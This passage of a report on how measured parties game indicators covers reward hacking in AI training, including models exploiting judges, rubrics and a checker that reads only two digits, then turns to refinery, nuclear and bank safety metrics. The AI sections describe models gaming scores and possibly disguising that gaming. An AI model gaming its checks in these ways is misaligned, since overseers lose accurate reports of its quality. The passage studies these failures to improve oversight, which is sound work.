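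Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The method therefore reduces the weight on behaviours that are easy to fake, but doesn't necessarily drop them, because they can still carry some information. The ordinary rule for guessing who had a high income deducted about 0.4 shillings for each text sent. The resistant rule deducted about 0.1, added a similar deduction for evening texts, which were harder to fake, and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

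In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if, for example, the app guessed that they were high earners. The researchers varied whether the app used the ordinary rule or the resistant one, and whether it showed people the formula. They measured how far each payment was from what the person should have received. The table gives the typical error across all the characteristics they tested.

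| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Resistant | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. A public gaming-resistant rule had only 9.3% more error than the secret ordinary rule, avoiding about 59% of that increase. Both secret rules still had lower error than both public ones.

Secrecy probably looked more effective in this experiment than it would over a longer period. Participants who didn't know the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, and the researchers never gave anyone a hidden rule for a characteristic after showing them a public one. Each rule also applied for only a week at a time, so little could leak, whereas a developer faces the same regulator every year.

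The resistant rule's advantage may be overstated as well. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, which tends to select cases sensitive to manipulation. For income alone, the resistant rule's advantage when it was public was 5%, too small to distinguish from chance.

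Many companies respond to gaming by refitting their rules to the latest data. Björkegren and colleagues also simulated this, using three behaviours, and found that it could fail badly. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and 4,198 once people responded to it. Refitting moved weight away from the most heavily faked behaviour and cut the error to 1,491, but the next refit moved the weight back and the error rose to 4,215. The error was still swinging after 1,000 rounds, while the resistant rule's error was about 7.

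They chose that example to show how much damage manipulation can do. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, refitting nearly matched the resistant rule after about four rounds and then got worse, though only slightly for income. Still, a regulator that cuts the weight of whatever developers gamed the year before could end up alternating between two sets of indicators, and developers could predict the next change, unlike with rotation.

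A regulator would find the resistant method hard to copy. It needs an estimate of how hard each indicator is to game, and the researchers got theirs by paying more than a thousand people at random. There are only a few leading AI developers, and they would have reason to make gaming look hard during the trial. Asking outsiders is cheaper. When 171 people, some of them specialists, guessed how far Kenyans would change each behaviour, their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations, rules built on the guesses still did much better than the ordinary rule for income, and about the same for intelligence.

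The costs of gaming would also change over time. Phone users had to send each extra text themselves, week after week, but a company can pay once for software that prepares its agent for a certain kind of test and then use it every year. An indicator that is expensive to game in the first year may therefore be cheap to game by the third. A regulator that published a resistant rule would have to keep estimating those costs and adjusting the weights, and each adjustment would cause a series break.

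## Experiments in AI training

An AI model in training adapts to a measure over a few hundred rounds of scoring, whereas teachers and phone users took weeks or years, and researchers can rerun the training under a different rule. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a task, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the highest-rated ones more likely. When nobody can check an answer exactly, another AI model usually rates it, so the rating is only a proxy for quality.

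Researchers can track gaming as it develops by having a stronger judge grade the model at regular intervals. They keep those grades out of training so that they serve as an audit measure. Typically, the proxy score used in training and the stronger judge's score rise together at first, then the proxy score keeps rising while the judge's score falls, a pattern AI researchers call reward hacking.

A model can game a score without understanding the scoring rule. If an answer happens to exploit an error in the scoring, it gets a high rating, and training makes similar answers more common. A developer, however, can read the rule and plan around it, so the experiments are better evidence of how measures fail under sustained pressure than of how a developer would behave.

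### Groups of reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much it helps to use a group of reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. The team trained five base models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set each model's starting values and the sample of text it read. They then tuned each base model five times on the same human choices, again changing only the seed, to produce 25 reward models for each task and size.

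The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples of the familiar kind. At the largest of the three sizes, they predicted people's preferences between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed more when they were used to pick the best of many new answers. Two reward models with different base models picked different answers from 16 candidates more than half the time. A regulator that checked its indicators only against familiar cases could likewise wrongly conclude that they were interchangeable.

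The team then used groups of five reward models to choose among draft summaries, and counted how often the chosen draft beat one from the original model, as scored by a larger reward model. A single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. A group of five tuned from the same base model won 87.3%, and a group with five different base models won 90%, so using different base models more than doubled the gain over a single reward model. The method of combining the scores made little difference, and a plain average performed best or close to it.

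Full reinforcement learning optimizes harder against the scorers than picking among drafts does. Under reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most often with single reward models and least often with groups that had different base models. The larger reward model was trained on the same human choices as the scorers. A separate language model that was not trained on those choices detected more gaming, so an audit measure built from the same data as the indicators can understate the problem.

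Even the most diverse groups shared some errors, and training amplified them. After training for helpfulness, the assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the answers people had preferred and those they had rejected. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original text. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them. Every member of each group rewarded these habits, so averaging didn't remove them.

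Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a model's answers far from the reward models' training data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Safety indicators could fail together for a similar reason if regulators validated them all on weaker agents.

### Panels of AI judges

Afrin and Shihab audited AI judges without training a model. A small model wrote up to 32 answers to each question, and they selected the answer that a panel of judges scored highest on average. With four judges instead of one, the selected answer's score overstated its quality by a third less for one small model and by almost half less for another. The quality gap between the selected answer and the best one available shrank by only 10% and 16%. The panels contained different judges, so part of the improvement may come from which judges were used rather than how many.

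A stricter audit compared all 31 panels that five judges can form, using school mathematics problems where quality meant a correct answer. The five-judge panel picked a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, about 3 points more than single judges did on average, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. The panel also overestimated the quality of its chosen answers less than single judges did. This smaller overestimate could still be useful to a regulator, which needs an accurate estimate of how risky an agent is, even when that estimate is a poor guide to which of several versions is safest.

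Panels work less well when a model keeps training against them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics without correct answers. A judge estimated the probability that each solution was right, and the reward was the logarithm of that estimate. At first this worked almost as well as training with correct answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer runs, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. Some included a claim that their conclusion was the only logical one, and others repeated the final answer over and over.

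Rentschler and Roberts then replaced the judge with a panel made up of the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The panel averaged the logarithms of the four judges' probabilities, which ranks answers in the same order as multiplying them. One very low probability could therefore have given a bad answer a low score, but most of the judges accepted the same empty phrases.

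Showing the judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems prevented most of the damage. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The model in training had no indication of which problems these were.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studied training that relies on an automatic checker, using a task that made cheating easy to count. A model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each problem came with a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint passed the check. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and steered training away from the cheats they found, 95.2% were correct.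 Auditing every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2%.

Early audits are probably more useful than late ones. In a simplified simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy improved throughout training when 10% of accepted answers were cheats at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell from the beginning when half were. The more cheats there are among the rewarded answers, the more the reward favours further cheating.

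These checks worked because they relied on the correct answers, which a regulator does not have for loss of control. They also fed back into training, so they were not strictly audit measures. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) warn in *SimHack* that interventions during training give models an incentive to disguise the gaming.

### Many criteria with a shared gap

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer key. For these tasks, developers can use a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for each question, and have an AI judge mark each criterion as met or not. The score is the weighted share of criteria met. With 20 or 30 criteria per question, a rubric resembles a large indicator portfolio, and it can fail because of flaws in the judge or in the list of criteria.

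In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a weak judge and with a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies then rechecked the criteria the model had newly begun to meet. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions.

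The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made nearly the same mix of mistakes. Both gave credit for meeting only half of a two-part requirement, for claims that an answer implied but never stated, and for statements that were only loosely on topic. A panel of such judges would probably share these weaknesses.

A better judge doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. On medical questions with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when they graded by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate.

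About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and did not test a more balanced rubric. A safety checklist could easily have the same bias, because it is easier to confirm that a developer has a monitoring team and an incident form than to confirm that it has left no dangerous gaps.

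Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured how likely the model would be, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it gives when shown the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising long after that. However, training did not reward this likelihood, and it might stop working as a warning sign if a regulator attached a reward to it.

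### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a form of rotation in training. They trained models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with rubrics averaging 27 to 30 criteria. A cheap judge scored every answer. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another company, costing 20 times as much, graded the model on a separate benchmark with its own criteria.

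With the full rubric, the strong judge's score for the largest model on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A strong judge that was too harsh by a constant amount could not have caused the decline, because it would have lowered every score equally. Errors that changed as the model changed could have caused it, and Yang and colleagues can't fully rule them out.

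At every training step, Rubric Dropout removes a new random share of each question's criteria and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. A standard heading that satisfies the "well-organized" criterion then earns credit only at the steps when that criterion is kept.

The table shows the strong judge's average score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600, after gaming had begun. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

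| Model size | Questions | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain was 7 points, for the largest model on science questions. Dropout hardly changed models' peak scores, but it slowed the decline afterwards. By step 600, the largest model's science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The advantage persisted in longer training runs.

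On the science training questions, the cheap judge gave the largest model 94.8% with the full rubric and 95.7% with half the criteria removed. A regulator that saw only these training scores would not have known that one version was 7 points better than the other on the audit measure.

Yang and colleagues explain the effect with a simple calculation. Suppose an answer is ahead of the other answers to the same question by dₖ points on criterion k, and by u points in total. If the program removes each criterion with probability f, the answer's lead has

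average = (1 − f) × u

variance = f(1 − f) × Σdₖ²

Suppose one answer is 10 points ahead on a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of ten criteria. With f at 0.5, both lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the first and about 1.6 for the second. The training signal for a trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore much noisier than the signal for broad improvement, and models learn more slowly from noisy signals. The team treats this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

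On medical questions, removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. The team recommends removing 30% to 50%.

They also tried the opposite approach, putting more weight on criteria that separated good answers from bad ones. This scored 1.2 points below the full rubric, with more unjustified credits, possibly because the extra weight fell on the criteria that the model was learning to game. A regulator might be tempted to do the same once some indicators are saturated, by shifting weight to those on which developers still differ.

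### Removing similar criteria together

Dropout is weaker when criteria overlap. One medical rubric had three criteria on how rare an elbow injury in small children becomes after about age five. If the program removes each criterion with probability 0.5, it removes all three only 12.5% of the time, and otherwise at least one still rewards the same content. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes or keeps each group together, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time.

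The criteria often overlapped. In a check on science answers, removing half of them independently reduced the variation in scores between answers by only about 20%, because the remaining criteria carried much of the same information. Block Dropout reduced it by about 30%. In training, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent removal in all six combinations of model size and subject. For a regulator, this suggests drawing groups of related indicators at random instead of single indicators.

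These differences are small compared with the random variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting once. They repeated the dropout runs only for the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Independent removal of half the criteria scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, against 23.2 with the full rubric, so the 3-point gain in the table, the largest on medical questions, did not recur. Block Dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9, which was worse than independent removal in the first run and better in the second. Deng and colleagues, who studied models learning to write code, also found that the point at which gaming takes over varies substantially between repeated runs.

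The benefit of dropout is probably still real, but its size is much less certain. Dropout matched or beat the full rubric in all 12 comparisons in the table, and the gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model on science questions are about twice the difference between the two repeated runs.

### Keeping the scores comparable

Rotation usually makes scores harder to compare, but Yang and colleagues avoided this with two rules. First, they scored all 16 answers to a question at one step on the same subset of criteria. The training method uses only the differences among those 16 scores, so it didn't matter that the subset changed from one step to the next. If each answer had been scored on its own subset, an answer could have scored higher just because its criteria were easier. Second, every evaluation used the full list, so the scores at step 200 and step 600 measured the same thing. Keeping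 the full score required no extra judging, because the judge marked every criterion each time and the program left some out of the reward.

A regulator could similarly measure every developer on all its indicators each year, publish all the results, and then choose by lot which half counts towards penalties. The same half would count for every developer, and the published series would continue without a break.

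An indicator can become uninformative even when it is measured the same way throughout. The cheap judge's score on the training questions ended above 90% for every model in the table, with or without dropout, so it had little room to show further change. A different judge with different questions revealed the decline. A regulator that rotated its indicators in this way would still need an audit measure.

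Another approach is to repair the list of criteria, or rubric, before using it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI model writes bad answers that meet every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric that checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France would pass an answer that placed Paris in Asia. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. The rubric stays fixed during training, which keeps scores comparable, but it catches only the tricks that the first model can find. A regulator could hire people to find ways to game its indicators before it publishes them.

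### What carries over to a regulated company

The results on portfolios probably carry over best to risk indicators. Reward models and judges shared errors because they had learned from similar data or came from similar sources, and indicators that rely on one developer's logs or one AI judge share errors for the same reason. If anything, the experiments understate the problem for a regulator. The models in training could exploit errors in the scoring, but a developer can also relabel breaches, choose when to run the tests and help select the indicators.

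The results on dropout carry over less well to companies, because random removal leaves the average rewards for different tricks in the same proportion to one another. Dropout's benefit seems to come from how training responds to noise. A company can plan around the average, so a random draw has to work through fear or ignorance, as in the coin-toss and secret-test models.

The number of draws matters too. Dropout made hundreds of draws for one model, so good and bad luck largely evened out. A regulator that draws once a year would need decades to make even a small fraction as many.

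Dropout applies most directly to a developer's own training. A developer that trains its agent on a safety checklist faces the same problem as these researchers, and could train on random subsets of the checklist while reporting the score on the full list. A regulator could ask whether the developer does this, and could keep some criteria out of training entirely, for use in audits.

None of these experiments measured loss of control or tested whether rotation helps against a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The tasks were mostly summaries, medical and science questions, and school mathematics, and the models being trained were small.

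## Regulators that used indicator sets and paired indicators

Refineries, nuclear plants and banks have worked under safety indicators for years, with money and reputations depending on the results. Regulators usually changed the rules for everyone at once, so these records lack the clean comparisons of an experiment. But they are evidence of how companies with lawyers and long experience with the rules respond to the same measures year after year.

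### A low injury rate before an explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped far too much flammable liquid into a distillation column. The liquid spilled into a vent drum, which quickly overfilled and sent a geyser out of its stack, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB 2025), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), lists "process safety metrics" among the key issues.

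Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the pipes and tanks that hold them. BP judged safety at its plants mainly by how often people got hurt, a measure that includes slips, falls and vehicle accidents, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) during its investigation of the Texas City explosion, concluded that the injury rate had given a misleading picture of process safety. She feared that the same flaw was widespread in American industry, ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) reports.

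An injury rate can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose a refinery records 40 injuries a year, mostly strains and falls, and better boots and training prevent 15 of them. The rate drops by more than a third, and workers are safer from falls. But the chance that a level alarm on a distillation column fails is no lower, and it may be higher if the money for the boots came out of the maintenance budget.

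The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees workplace safety in the United States, also relied on injury rates and concentrated its inspections on sites where they were high. It made one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005. The board blamed OSHA for failing to enforce its own process-safety standard, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007). A low injury rate therefore reassured the managers and kept the inspectors away. The managers and OSHA should have caught each other's mistakes, but they had a common-mode error because both depended on the same indicator.

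The habit continued after the accident. In April 2010, managers from BP and the drilling company Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The rig blew up during the visit, killing 11 workers.

### Two indicators for each barrier

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out a more systematic approach for senior managers at chemical plants and other sites with major hazards. It assumes that a company already has systems for controlling its dangers and focuses on checking whether they still work. The company lists the ways it could lose control of a dangerous substance, such as corrosion or overfilling, and the barriers that prevent each one. It then gives every critical barrier a leading indicator, which shows whether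 people are doing the work that keeps the barrier sound, and a lagging indicator, which shows when the barrier has failed.

For alarms, the leading indicator might be the share of scheduled tests that technicians complete on time. The lagging indicator might be the number of alarms that fail in a test or a real emergency. Managers learn more from the pair than from either number alone.

| Alarm tests on schedule | Alarms found faulty | What it suggests |
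|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few | The barrier is sound, provided the tests are thorough |
| Yes | Many | Repairs don't follow the tests, or the tests come too seldom |
| No | Few | The plant has been lucky, or has faults that nobody has found |
| No | Many | The plant has neglected the barrier |

Having a pair of indicators for each safeguard also helps managers see where to look. The warning scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed for AI combines test findings and incidents into one overall level, so a rise in the level doesn't show which safeguard is at fault. An AI developer that followed the British guidance would keep a separate pair for each safeguard. For human review of an agent's logs, it might track the share of logs read on time and the number of breaches that reached a customer after a reviewer had passed them.

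Paired indicators can still share a weakness. A technician who marks tests as done without opening the instrument raises the number recorded as on schedule and also finds fewer faults, so both indicators improve. The remedy is to count alarms that failed in real use separately, or to have an outsider repeat a random sample of the tests, and either could serve as an audit measure.

### Four tiers, two of them public

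After Texas City, CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union lead the writing of a voluntary standard for leading and lagging indicators. API published the standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, in 2010 and a third edition in 2021. It sorts indicators into four tiers, and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2016) describes what belongs in each.

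| Tier | What it covers | Example | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major process safety incidents | A large leak that kills or injures workers | Public |
| 2 | Less severe incidents | A smaller leak with minor consequences | Public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure rises until a relief valve opens | The site itself |
| 4 | Lapses in operating discipline | Inspections fall overdue | The site itself |

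The personal-injury rate is not in the table. Keim, testifying to the Chemical Safety Board for API, cited the panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker, which reviewed BP's refineries and concluded that excellent personal safety statistics give no indication of process safety.

Public and internal tiers suit different kinds of indicator. Leaks look much the same at any refinery, so one definition can cover the whole industry and the public can compare companies. Challenges and lapses depend on a site's equipment, so each site can choose measures that fit its own dangers. Keeping these measures internal also helps protect them from gaming. A rise in reported relief-valve openings may mean that the plant is running closer to its limits, or that staff have become more honest about reporting. If a regulator published the number and criticised increases, staff could bring it down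 by not reporting. The drawback is that outsiders see only the lagging half of the pair.

### Whether the leading measures predict anything

The tiers form a pyramid, with many small events at the bottom and a few disasters at the top. AIChE justifies this structure by saying that minor incidents come before major ones, so more frequent small events may warn that a large one is near. It promises managers that a well-chosen set of indicators will serve as a "crystal ball". The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) agrees that companies must track process safety separately from injuries, but holds that neither lagging nor leading indicators predict future events. It says leading indicators give managers a chance to deal with problems as they develop.

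Both are professional judgements, and little data exists that could settle the matter. One refinery has too few major accidents to show a pattern, so researchers would have to pool many sites. Suppose 50 refineries have good leading indicators and 50 have poor ones, and the poor group has twice as many major accidents per site, 0.2 a year against 0.1. After one year the expected totals are 10 and 5, a difference that chance could easily produce. After four years they are 40 and 20, which chance alone would seldom produce. A useful study is therefore feasible, but only if the sites measure the same things and share the results. Under the API standard, each site chooses its own lower-tier indicators and keeps them internal, which protects them from gaming but makes it very hard to find out whether they work.

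Without such a study, the better guide is whether a small event lies on the path to the large one. Too much pressure can both open a relief valve and burst a vessel, whereas a sprained ankle shares no cause with a burst vessel, except perhaps a careless culture. This explains why the injury rate at Texas City was uninformative about the risk of a major accident. The same reasoning suggests that a regulator worried about loss of control of AI should count the times a safeguard stopped an agent from exceeding its permissions, rather than factual mistakes, which are easier to count but lie on a different path.

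### Nuclear power and a surrogate with a known link

American nuclear regulators had the advantage of being able to calculate how their surrogate measures relate to the final harm. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that living near a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to either a person's risk of sudden accidental death or their risk of dying of cancer. Nobody can measure such small increases, so the NRC uses two surrogates. Core damage frequency is the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. Large early release frequency is the estimated yearly chance that a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave.

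The benchmark values are 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. NRC staff linked these values to the goals roughly as follows. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 yearly chance of dying in some accident, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. If a large early release has a 3% chance of killing a given person living close to the plant, the benchmark implies

1/100,000 × 0.03 = 3 in 10 million

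which is below the limit. For cancer, the yearly risk was about 2 in 1,000, so the limit is 2 in a million. A severe accident with an open containment building might give a nearby resident a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer, and

1/10,000 × 0.004 = 4 in 10 million

is again below the limit, by a factor of five. Each step can be wrong, but critics can check each step and replace a number they dispute. For loss of control of AI, nobody can yet supply the middle number, the probability of catastrophe given a certain breach rate.

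The surrogates come from models of the plant, in which engineers estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail and combine the estimates. If a model leaves out a cause of accidents, the estimated frequency will be too low, and a company that wants to relax a safety requirement has little reason to look for omissions.

By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five large ones had suffered severe core damage: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 2,900 reactor-years, a rate over three times the American benchmark. The comparison is rough and isn't a fair test of American plants, since most of the five had other designs and regulators. But one tsunami caused three of the five cases, and a calculation that treated the Fukushima reactors as failing independently would have made that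 outcome look almost impossible.

### Green in more than 99% of reports

The NRC also publishes a set of indicators based on events at the plants. Since 2000, operators have reported about 17 numbers for each reactor every quarter, on matters such as emergency shutdowns, coolant leaks, the reliability of backup systems, emergency drills and workers' exposure to radiation. The NRC rates each number green, white, yellow or red, from best to worst. It doesn't average the indicators, and a single white one brings closer oversight.

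The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first years of the scheme in 2006. From 2001 to 2005, operators filed more than 30,000 indicator reports, and fewer than 1% fell outside the acceptable range. Almost every box on the NRC's public charts has also been green since then, so the indicators do little to distinguish between plants.

The thresholds explain much of this saturation. The NRC counts a plant's unplanned emergency shutdowns, or scrams, per 7,000 hours of operation, which is most of a year. The green range ends at three scrams, yellow begins above six and red above 25. The NRC based the green limit on plants' records in the 1990s, so that roughly the worst one in twenty would exceed it. American reactors now average fewer than one scram per 7,000 hours. The saturation partly reflects real improvement, since it is hard to hide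 a reactor shutting down and leaving the grid.

Some of the indicators are easier for plants to manipulate. One counts large power reductions that a plant makes within 72 hours of discovering a problem. A plant that finds a leaking valve on Monday can wait until Thursday to reduce power, and the reduction then counts as planned. Industry representatives also worried that counting scrams would make operators hesitate before shutting a reactor down by hand, the kind of distortion that Campbell described.

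If each of 17 indicators is outside green 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, a plant shows all green in about 92% of quarters, whether it is excellent or just adequate. A green rating can also hide a trend. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The plant's indicators had given no warning, and its coolant leakage had risen over the preceding years but stayed well within the permitted limit.

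Inspections provide detail that the colours leave out. The same audit counted more than 4,000 inspection findings in the five years and reported that 79 of 103 plants had come under closer oversight at some point. About 97% of the findings were green too, but each described a particular fault at a particular plant, which an inspector could follow up. The NRC has kept most of the thresholds the same, accepting saturation so that a scram rate from 2003 can still be compared with today's. An AI regulator could accept the same trade-off for a minimum standard, but it would need inspectors and would have to publish the underlying numbers as well as the colours, because ratings that are nearly all green do little to show which developer is safest.

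### Thirteen indicators of a dangerous bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, decided that the largest banks should hold extra capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The amount depends on how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world's financial system. Nobody can observe that damage before the bank fails, so the committee uses a score built from 13 indicators in five categories, with each category making up 20% of the score. Banks with higher scores fall into higher buckets, and moving up a bucket raises the requirement by 0.5% to 1% of a bank's assets, weighted by their risk. For a bank with €1 trillion of such assets, that is €5 billion to €10 billion.

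On paper this is a strong set of indicators, because the categories cover different activities, no indicator dominates, and a bank would have to shrink many businesses to lower its score substantially. But the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) shows how the regulator gets the data for each indicator.

| Category (20% each) | Read on the last day of the year | Added up over the year |
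|---|---|---|
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims, foreign liabilities | |
| Size | Total exposures | |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities with other financial firms, securities issued | |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients | Payments, underwriting, trading volume |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | |

Ten of the 13 indicators, with more than four-fifths of the weight, are measured on a single date. A bank can look smaller, simpler and less connected at the same time by shrinking for the last days of December and growing again in January, a practice supervisors call window dressing.

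### How much banks shrink in December

A December dip by itself proves little, because markets go quiet over the holidays and other rules also use year-end figures. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) isolates the effect of the score by comparing banks with different reasons to game it. A bank far from the edge of a bucket gains little from a small reduction, while a bank close to the edge may save billions. The paper uses quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. Together these banks held 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that banks trade directly with one another and with clients.

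Before the extra requirements took effect in 2016, banks near an edge and other banks behaved much alike in December. Afterwards, the banks near an edge cut their derivatives significantly more than the others. The score accounted for about half of the year-end fall, or roughly €30 trillion, about 5% of global activity. These are notional amounts, the sums on which the contracts' payments depend, so the money at risk is far smaller. A summary published four months later, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), put the reduction at about 3% to 5%.

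Derivatives make up only 6.67% of the score, but banks still cut them temporarily because a small drop in the score can take a bank below a threshold. An indicator's contribution is the bank's share of the total for all banks in the sample, in hundredths of a percent, times the indicator's weight. A bank with 4% of all derivatives gets 400 × 0.0667, or about 26.7 points. If it cuts them by a quarter for a few days, its share falls to about 3.03% and its contribution to 20.2. A bank at 132 points would drop to 125.5, below the 130 at which the extra requirements begin, and save billions in capital. The bank can plan the cut because the thresholds are fixed and the committee publishes the totals and each bank's indicators, as the Basel Committee (2025) did for that year's assessment.

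The evidence for other indicators is less conclusive. Naylor and colleagues also found that banks under more pressure from the score cut back more on repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds, but this result was less robust. Repos matter because they count towards several indicators. One study they review found that repo volumes at European banks fall by about 25% at year-end. Another found that year-end scores were lower than scores calculated from neighbouring quarters, and estimated that, as a result, up to 13 banks faced lower requirements between 2014 and 2020 and three were left off the list of important banks. *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a study by Pliszka and Schlam for Germany's central bank, also found a pattern that suggests window dressing.

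Banks dispute this. ISDA's *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024), which the derivatives industry's association wrote with two other financial trade bodies, objects that the concern lacks robust evidence. The objection has some force for indicators other than derivatives, because nobody has separated the score's effect on them from other December effects, but it is weak for derivatives. A quiet holiday season would affect all the banks being compared, and it wouldn't have started to affect those near an edge more strongly once the rule took effect. Naylor and colleagues work for central banks and for the institution that hosts the committee, so they were not disinterested, but neither are the associations, whose members pay for the extra capital.

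Gaming by one bank also hurts honest banks. Because each score is a share of the total, a cut by one bank raises the share of every bank that didn't cut. In the example, a competitor that also held 4% of derivatives and changed nothing would gain about 0.3 points, which is usually trivial but could push a bank at 129.8 over the threshold. An AI regulator that ranked developers against one another would create the same problem, since every developer that gamed its tests would make the honest ones look worse.

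### One date, many indicators

The thirteen indicators failed in the way the common-cause model predicts, because a single trick worked on most of them. The committee had designed them to cover different subjects, but their timing was alike. The banking record adds shared timing to the similarities that reliability engineers look for, such as shared staff or software. More indicators would not have helped if the committee had measured those on 31 December too.

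In March 2024 the committee proposed replacing the snapshots with averages over the year. It considered averages of daily, month-end and quarter-end values and favoured daily ones. The table shows why the choice matters. Each entry is the fall in the reported figure when a bank cuts an activity by 20% for a week at a time.

| When the bank cuts | Year-end value | Quarter-end average | Month-end average | Daily average |
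|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week of the year | 20% | 5% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Last week of each quarter | 20% | 20% | 6.7% | 1.5% |
| Last week of each month | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4.6% |

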